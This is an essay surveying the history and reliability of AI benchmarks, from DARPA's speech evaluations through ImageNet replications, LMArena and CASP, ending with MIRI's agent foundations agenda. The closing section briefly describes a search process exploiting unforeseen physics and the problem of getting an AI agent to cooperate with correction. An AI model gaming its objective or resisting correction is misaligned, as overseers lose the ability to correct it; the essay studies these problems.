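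In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, complained that speech recognition researchers built elaborate systems from which "no simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained". Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, recounts that DARPA tried a program based on classical AI in 1972, judged it a failure and ended it after three years. Liberman also reports that the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

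### The common task framework in speech recognition

To restart its speech program, DARPA needed protection from exaggerated claims. Koch and Peterson credit the solution to Allen Sears, who managed the program, while Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan from the National Security Agency. The proceedings of a March 1987 DARPA workshop show that Sears was in charge and that performance evaluation was high on the agenda, but they do not establish who had the idea.

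In the common task framework, the sponsor consults the researchers and then publishes an exact definition of the task and a plan for scoring it. A neutral referee, in this case the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), writes the scoring software and gives every team a copy. All teams receive the same recordings with correct transcripts, some for building their systems and some for practice tests. The referee withholds another set until the day of the evaluation, then scores every team's output on it. Afterward, the teams must explain their methods to the sponsor and one another.

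The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. One of Liberman's tests of Google's voice search illustrates how crude this measure is. Liberman asked, "When was Hadley Wickham's book ggplot2 published?", and the transcript had "Wickham zbook" in place of "Wickham's book". Two errors in seven words make an error rate of 29%, but the search still returned the right book.

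Koch and Peterson describe the first competition, in 1987, as a match between two systems. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system of rules that experts had written from their knowledge of speech. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the individual sounds in a word. Each state has some probability of producing a given acoustic signal and some probability of leading to each other state. The program estimates these probabilities from transcribed recordings, so no one has to write down what a vowel sounds like. It then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

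BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model decisively beat the rule-based one. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, said linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering".

The two contests seem to have settled an argument that data-based methods were already winning, so they probably did not convert the field by themselves. Church and Mercer (1993) described the move toward these methods in speech research as a consensus that took 20 years to form, so it must have begun well before 1987. They gave some of the credit to shared collections of recordings, one of which DARPA had paid for.

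Benchmarks visibly changed how researchers worked. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal measure of success. At a larger conference in 2010, all 274 did. The conferences were different, but that doesn't explain a change from none to all. Some researchers complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again". But because the scoring software was public, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Many groups took part without DARPA funding because they wanted the data and a chance to learn the others' methods. A talk abstract from the American science association AAAS (2011) describes the tests as a precaution against fraud that turned out to speed up communication and make it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

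In Myers's study, the NIH had to offer scientists a lot of money to get them to change their research topics slightly. DARPA got speech researchers to make a bigger change, probably because they had so little to give up. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. If so, the common task framework should be compared with no funding, rather than with well-funded researchers following their own curiosity.

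### From many methods to one

Machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, developed shared tests in a different way during the same years. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how researchers came to split each dataset into training data and test data, and to rank methods by their scores on the test data. Unlike DARPA, they usually published the test data too. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians advised keeping test data locked away and practitioners put it on the internet.

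For about 25 years, researchers used shared tests while still working on a variety of methods. Decision trees were popular because people could read them, and support vector machines because they came with mathematical guarantees. With the small datasets and slow computers of the time, all the main methods were reasonably accurate, so researchers could choose among them for other reasons. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it.

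In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph after training on more than a million labeled images. Its error rate was over ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. AlexNet's design was close to that of a 1989 network, but graphics chips, which perform many calculations at once, had allowed its builders to increase the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million.

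Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, suited a field that judged work mainly by accuracy. Its accuracy kept rising as people added data and computing power. Nobody could explain its answers, and it needed enormous amounts of data and electricity, but neither drawback affected the score. For a researcher who needed a record score to publish, the safest approach was to modify the best existing network slightly. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when only one of two tasks is measured.

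The same change moved power to companies. In the 1980s DARPA chose the tasks. By the 2010s Google and Facebook had the most data and computers, and they hired many of the leading researchers. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can produce very high yields but reduces diversity.

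*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their study, describes benchmarks and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks favored deep learning because it was accurate. Deep learning in turn made people more dependent on benchmarks, because reviewers could not examine an opaque network's reasoning and relied mostly on its score.

### What publication counts can show about cause

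Koch and Peterson's counts show that papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while papers on the other methods stayed roughly level. They interpret this as a decline for the other methods because the field was growing so fast. If 500 papers a year discuss decision trees while the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000, their share falls from 10% to 2.5%, though nobody may have stopped working on decision trees. The counts are therefore good evidence that the field's growth went to deep learning, but weaker evidence that researchers abandoned other methods.

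The counts also have gaps. Koch and Peterson searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords, so they would miss a researcher who used a support vector machine as a routine tool without mentioning it there. Their 14 venues exclude the International Conference on Learning Representations, which *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes as the venue closest to deep learning. The conference began in 2013, so leaving it out probably understates the rise.

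The timing is consistent with ImageNet having redirected the field, but other changes came at nearly the same time. Researchers had learned to train neural networks on graphics chips in the late 2000s, large datasets were appearing, and Google founded its deep learning laboratory in 2011, a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Benchmarks alone also cannot have caused a monoculture, because the field had already used them for 25 years without one developing.

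More plausibly, cheap computing and large datasets gave deep learning its advantage, and the benchmark made that advantage hard to ignore. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without striking results on a test everyone understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept it. This is a participant's judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Publication counts for the whole field can't test it, but one could check whether areas of AI that had a large public benchmark early switched to deep learning sooner than areas that got one late.

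### Few datasets from few institutions

If benchmarks shape what people work on, it matters how many there are and who makes them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied both questions using Papers With Code, a public catalog maintained by volunteers and Facebook's AI laboratory. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation, and examined which datasets people used for 133 tasks between 2015 and 2020.

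Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If x_i is the number of times people used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 if people use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets and 100 uses would have this value if one dataset accounted for 68 uses and the other four for 8 each.

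The coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 over the period, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The increase was smaller in language research, where whether the coefficient rose or fell depended somewhat on the statistical model. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses.

Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. In half of the task communities, at least 57.8% of the papers used such datasets. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images. People were creating suitable datasets, but other researchers neglected them. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch suggested that a researcher may know of a better dataset but use the famous one because reviewers will recognize it.

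Koch and colleagues excluded datasets that nobody else had reused, so use across all datasets was even more unequal than these figures indicate. But the data begin three years after AlexNet, so they cannot show how much ImageNet changed research. Koch also stressed in the interview that the study did not test whether concentration does harm. Some concentration is useful, because scores are comparable only if people use the same test, and a good dataset can cost millions of dollars.

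Company announcements from 2025 show nearly the opposite problem, with developers highlighting many different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released 139 models. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. Because these figures count announcements and the earlier ones count papers, they do not show that concentration has fallen among researchers. Under the common task framework, the sponsor chose the test and a referee ran it, but the announcements show that developers now often choose the tests by which the public judges them. Baack and colleagues regard this as marketing more than measurement.

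A developer can also fund a benchmark used to test its own models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI funded its creation, and neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI had announced a model that did well on it.

### Whether the narrowing was worth it

Defenders of benchmarks can point to thirty unproductive years of argument before 1987 and rapid progress since. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes the speed to three practices that reinforce one another: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and competing on a defined challenge. When all three take almost no effort, many people can improve on the latest result at once. The Netflix Prize had data and a challenge but little code sharing, so entrants could not simply start from a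 rival's program. In Liberman's experience with language technology, error rates usually fell by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they reached a limit set by the task and the data.

Benchmarks also let unpopular ideas win, which I think is the best argument for them. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book attacking the simple neural networks of the time and proving that they could not solve certain easy problems. Adding layers overcomes this limitation, but work on neural networks nearly stopped for almost two decades. Supporters had no shared test on which they could have answered the criticism. In 1988 and again in 2012, a method that many experts looked down on beat the one they preferred on a test both sides accepted.

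Critics answer that a method can succeed only if researchers keep working on it long enough. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) borrows the biological term *exaptation*, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Jaw bones of early mammals became part of the ear, and graphics chips built for video games made deep learning practical. An idea that will later prove useful in this way may score badly for years, and researchers will drop it if publication depends on scores. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but older statistical methods dominated the field until the 2010s. Anyone with a new approach had to compete against years of engineering already put into the old one.

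The obvious objection is that all of Lotfi and colleagues' examples eventually succeeded, some while benchmarks were dominant. They concede that nobody can point to the ideas that were lost. They compare the situation to conservation, in which people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they admit that computing costs and industry's role may also have caused this. The conservation comparison justifies funding some unfashionable work but doesn't show how much.

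The two sides also accuse each other of the *streetlight effect*, which means working where progress is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be. The statistician Ben Recht, quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, says that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that people can pursue by making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made the reverse charge in 2017, after Recht and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy. He replied that refusing to use methods that work until someone has a theory of them is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Both complaints can be fair, because theorems and leaderboards each show progress clearly on only part of the problem.

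Recent proposals for reform differ on who should have more control over benchmarks. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for a single, continually updated system of tests with quality control like that of university entrance exams. That would make it harder for companies to choose tests that make their models look good, but whoever ran the system would gain even more influence over what people work on.

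In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that reviewers instead ask what an idea predicts and whether an experiment confirms it. For example, some researchers train networks on blends of two images in the belief that this makes a network's output change smoothly from one image to the other. Anyone can check this by feeding a trained network a series of blends. The test takes little computing power and doesn't require a record score. Researchers would still use benchmarks to see whether a finding holds more widely.

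### How large models bear on the dispute

Koch and Peterson acknowledged in 2024 that the best argument for the monoculture might be that it was bringing AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence. François Chollet, who created a popular deep learning library, had told them that the field had been in "diminishing returns territory for years" and would eventually have to explore new directions. But in the fall of 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, both using large neural networks. It is now hard to argue that benchmarks led the field into a dead end as far as ability is concerned.

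The success also counts against Polanyi's view that scientists do best when nobody directs them. DARPA and then the technology companies set narrow, practical tasks, and work on these tasks advanced a much broader goal than most of the sponsors had in mind. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017 and tested it on standard translation benchmarks. Others then found that it worked for a wide range of other tasks.

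It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to benchmarks. Large models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and companies spent far more on them than any leaderboard required. We also cannot know what other methods would have achieved with the same money. Progress on benchmarks has carried over much less well to the goals of understanding thought and building systems that can explain their answers. Koch and Peterson make a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which largely solved the prediction task without explaining how proteins fold.

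Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks worked well for making AI capable, but doubt that this is evidence they would work for making it safe or aligned. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they have yet to agree on the standards for whether a system is aligned, so a popular early test might end up defining the goal instead of measuring progress toward it. Lotfi and colleagues also point out that a few people had persisted in developing neural networks for decades before ImageNet. They doubt that alignment researchers have a comparable stock of neglected ideas whose value a benchmark could reveal.

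## Tests of whether better benchmark scores meant real progress

A model may score well on a benchmark because it is good at the task, or because years of competition have fitted it to one set of test questions. The best known audit to separate these explanations tested existing models on new photographs like those in ImageNet, the benchmark on which AlexNet won in 2012.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

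Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps used to build ImageNet. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same years. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to select the photographs in grids of 48 that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share who selected it, its selection frequency, roughly measures how easy it is to recognize. For each of the 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues chose ten new photographs with the same mix of selection frequencies as the old ones.

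Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On the more lenient measure that gives a model five guesses, the best model of 2018 lost about five years' worth of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests, and the model that had been first came third. In percentage points, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

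new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The expected score on the new test was about 46% for a model that scored 60% on the old one, and about 69% for a model that scored 80%. A 20-point lead on the old test grew to about 22 points on the new one.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. If researchers had been overfitting their models to the photographs in the old test, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures that even poorly funded groups could afford to use. There, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on a new one.

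Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were a little harder. To see how much this could matter, they drew two more test sets from the same pool.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ones workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

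The labels in all three sets were correct, but accuracy varied by about 14 points across the sets, roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks newer than AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then found a flaw in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Most photographs in the Flickr pool were harder to recognize than ImageNet's. A Flickr photograph with a high selection frequency was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same frequency to be a hard one that had happened to get generous workers. Similarly, if someone flips each of 1,000 fair coins ten times, about one will land heads every time. It will match a two-headed coin on this test but behave differently on the next ten flips.

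Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one, so the new test was harder. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Recht and colleagues had left open the possibility that tuning to the old photographs inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not have changed the ranking. Because so few points remained unexplained, any such inflation was probably no more than a few points.

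### Why reused tests still ranked models correctly

Statisticians had good reasons to expect larger errors. If researchers choose k models in advance and test them all on n examples, the largest error in the measured scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose each model after seeing how the earlier ones did, it can reach the order of √(k/n). With 50,000 photographs and 10,000 models, and ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 1.4 percentage points and the second about 45. ImageNet researchers chose models in the second way for years, but the errors were nowhere near 45 points.

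The evidence of real progress extends beyond ImageNet. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, builds a check into each one. Entrants submit predictions for a whole test set, but the public leaderboard uses only part of it, and Kaggle decides the winner on the rest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 contests. Among the 34 that used plain accuracy, the scores agreed closely in all but one, whose organizers had not split the data properly at random. Even among the top tenth of entries, the difference was usually small, often less than a point. The worst exceptions were contests with very little test data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people.

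One explanation is that the models resembled one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, whereas models with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would have agreed on 62%. Testing a model that closely resembles an old one gives a researcher little new chance of scoring well by luck. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity lets a community test about four times as many models before the usual statistical guarantee fails. The similarity that critics of the deep learning monoculture complain about may therefore have helped keep ImageNet, the field's main test, reliable.

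Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of both studies, had earlier proposed another explanation with Avrim Blum. Researchers mostly pay attention to a new score only if it beats the record, so they learn little from the test beyond whether a model beat the record. This gives them little information to overfit to.

These explanations concern new photographs similar to ImageNet's. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether ImageNet's ranking of models would also hold on a very different dataset. Their dataset, *ImageNot*, has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but differs in nearly every other way. The categories are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet lacks. A program picked the images from a huge web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget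 for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order. Each also improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion.

Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment shows that the nine designs deserved their ranking, but it doesn't quite support their inference that researchers could have made much the same improvements with a different dataset. They chose the designs for their influence, and a design generally became influential by doing well on ImageNet. A design that would have excelled on ImageNot but did badly on ImageNet might never have been published, so the experiment can't rule out that researchers passed over a better one.

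In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful to other researchers mainly for their rankings rather than their scores. Noisy labels matter less for a ranking because they lower every model's score. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends that anyone ranking models with unreliable labelers collect one label per example, rather than pay several people to agree on labels for fewer examples.

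### How a ranking can be right and the claim wrong

Suppose model A labels 90% of test photographs correctly and model B labels 80%. On photographs taken in a dim warehouse, both score 30 percentage points lower. A is still better than B, as it was on the benchmark, but anyone who bought A expecting 90% accuracy will get four wrong labels in every ten.

Comparisons with people are vulnerable to this problem. By 2015 the best model had an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet with five guesses per image, compared with about 5% for a trained human labeler. A harder selection of photographs could have reversed this result, which many took to mean that machines had overtaken people at recognizing objects. The gap was under 2 points, and Recht and colleagues later moved models' scores on this measure by 10 points just by selecting photographs differently. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about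 as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

A more basic problem is a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine this for ImageNet. Each photograph has one official label, although about a fifth have several plausible ones. Models get five guesses per photograph to compensate, but this produces odd results. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer on a street, a model that guesses the breed plus "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses closely related breeds, the mailbox and the street sign gets none. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports using ImageNet to rank methods for classifying images, but not to estimate how often a method will be right elsewhere.

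Language tests gave clearer examples of what researchers call *shortcut learning*, in which a program scores well without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In one popular task, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a simple program shown only the second sentence was right 67% of the time on the best known dataset, about twice the rate of guessing. The people paid to write contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "no", so the program could answer without comparing the sentences.

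Google's language model BERT had reached 77% on a test of choosing the assumption that makes an argument work, only three points below untrained people. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that words such as "not" often gave away the answer. When they added a reversed version of each question so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. BERT had beaten earlier models on the original test, and anyone could reproduce that ranking, but the claim that it had nearly learned to follow arguments was wrong.

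Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) extended this criticism to benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarize the argument, people can build a faithful benchmark for a task only if they can specify the task well. Classifying a given set of X-rays may meet that condition, but understanding language does not, because nobody has a list of what it includes from which to draw a fair sample. Adding more tasks to a benchmark therefore doesn't show that it is representative.

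I think this objection is right about what such scores can prove, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The models that improved on broad benchmarks after 2021 also got better at many things the benchmarks left out, including research mathematics. A score can be a helpful sign of general ability even if no one can say what fraction of that ability the test covers.

Combining many tasks also weakens the property that made ImageNet trustworthy. Hardt compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which each task votes on the models. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2, B's stays at 1.67, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak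 models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

Tests borrowed from psychology may not measure the same ability in language models as in people. Psychologists have studied how children's results on tests of understanding other people's beliefs relate to that ability in daily life, so they can infer that a child who passes probably has it. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that making the same inference about a language model requires a separate theory of how its answers relate to the ability, and separate evidence. Without these, a test may miss much of the ability or measure something irrelevant, such as familiarity with the test's wording.

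### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, seemed to avoid many of these problems. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula converts the votes into a rating for each model, and a model rated 38 points above another wins about 55% of their direct contests. Users keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed test to memorize. By 2025, companies were announcing their Arena ranks along with their new models.

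Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher because of chance differences in the votes. If identical models' ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will look about 20 points better than it is, on average.

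Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so these trials don't establish which entry was better, but they show how far chance can move a model in the rankings.

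LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, for which they give two inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena points out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. It also says that any company could test privately, under rules it had published in March 2024. Still, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

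LMArena is probably right that luck accounts for little in the long run. But private testing also lets developers learn what Arena visitors like, and new votes can't remove that advantage. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for about 30%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of people, so the gain on the real leaderboard may be much smaller.

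In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The votes accurately reflected visitors' preference for the unreleased version's answers, but they were poor evidence about the model Meta released.

### Leaked questions and saturated tests

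ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of training images that everyone could inspect. Large language models learn from much of the internet, which may include the test questions, the answers and discussions of both, a problem called *contamination*. A milder form is practice on similar questions, which Hardt compares to choosing between a better student who hadn't prepared for the exam and a worse one who had crammed. Hardt's group proposes training every model on the same examples of the task just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

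Giving every model practice on a test before scoring it appears to restore some of the earlier stability in rankings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed noticeably at first, but agreed much better after each model had practiced using a method that needs no separate training examples. On two tests that had already agreed, the rankings stayed consistent after practice. But equal practice can't fully correct for a model that has memorized the answers.

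SWE-bench Verified shows how several of these faults can combine. It gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and checks its repairs by running the project's tests. When researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs. In August 2024, OpenAI published the Verified version, whose tasks people had screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer trusted this version and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

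After top scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining tasks were too hard or faulty. It reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct repairs. These faulty tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every bug properly might score only about 84%. A much higher score could mean that the model had seen the expected answers, and OpenAI concluded that solutions had leaked into training data. The benchmark was therefore least informative among the top scores, where companies were competing over a few points.

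A benchmark is *saturated* when top scores are so high that it no longer separates methods, which has often happened within two years. Researchers released GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and models passed its human baseline in about a year. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted from 2019 until early 2021. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% the next month.

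*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. Keeping the test questions secret did not clearly reduce saturation, but having experts select them did. Secrecy should have helped if leaked questions were the main cause, so the finding suggests that many benchmarks saturated because models really had learned to do the tasks being tested. But the benchmarks differed in many ways, and expert-selected questions may take longer to saturate only because they are harder.

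One remedy is to keep adding questions that the best current models get wrong, but Hardt's group has proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. Another is to have AI models grade one another when people can no longer judge the answers. Hardt notes in an essay that AI judges favor themselves, and that statisticians can correct this bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction saves no more than half of the human labeling, which helps little if the problem is finding people who can judge the answers at all.

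### Predicting protein structures nobody had published

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has an answer key that doesn't depend on human judges in this way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP runs every two years. Before each round, its organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are unpublished and have just been determined or soon will be. Entrants receive only the amino acid sequence and usually have a few weeks to submit a predicted shape. Independent assessors then compare the entries with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted which.

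A model can't have memorized a structure that nobody has released. Each round also uses new proteins, so entrants can't gradually tune their methods to an old test, and they get an official score only once every two years. Most importantly, the test is almost identical to what biologists wanted to do, which was to learn a protein's shape from its sequence before anyone had done the experiment. The targets aren't a random sample of proteins, though, because each must be one that a laboratory was studying and was able to solve.

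The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom. A prediction that scores around 90 is roughly as good as a structure determined by experiment.

For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best entrants' typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60. AlphaFold predicted a good overall shape for 24 of 43 difficult protein parts, while the next best method managed 14. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all proteins. CASP was nearly saturated for single proteins, but a near-perfect score there meant the predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements.

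Evidence that the better scores carried over to laboratory work came quickly. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, had tried for about ten years to work out a protein's structure from its X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, his group solved it in half an hour. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and experimenters routinely used them to interpret their own data.

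For 2022 the organizers dropped some older categories and added others, including the shapes of RNA molecules and the way small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. DeepMind did not enter, but many leading teams built on AlphaFold, whose code it had released. By one measure, predictions of how several proteins fit together were nearly twice as accurate as in 2020. For RNA, however, traditional methods did better than deep learning, and in 2024 predictions were still much weaker than for proteins. That year DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* reports that it improved on existing methods by at least 50% in predicting interactions involving these molecules.

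CASP's original task left out much of what biologists want to know about proteins. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape, but the test mostly compared one prediction with one measured structure. It also gave no credit for explaining how a protein folds into its shape. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* illustrates the difference between predicting and explaining with a neural network that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. Researchers found that the forces implied by its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation.

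## How alignment agendas have stated their central problem

Alignment researchers have nothing like CASP's answer key, since many of them worry most about AI systems that nobody has built yet. A group had to choose a substitute before it could publish a research agenda, which states the problems the group thinks need solving and how it plans to work on them.

### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), he later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the group turned to alignment around 2003. Technical research became its main work in 2013.

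In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to know what theory people would need before they could trust a machine smarter than themselves. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to get the agent to cooperate while its makers correct their mistakes.

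Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could settle these questions. In an experiment they cite, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a computer search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified oscillations from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find much stranger solutions that its makers had not thought to test for.

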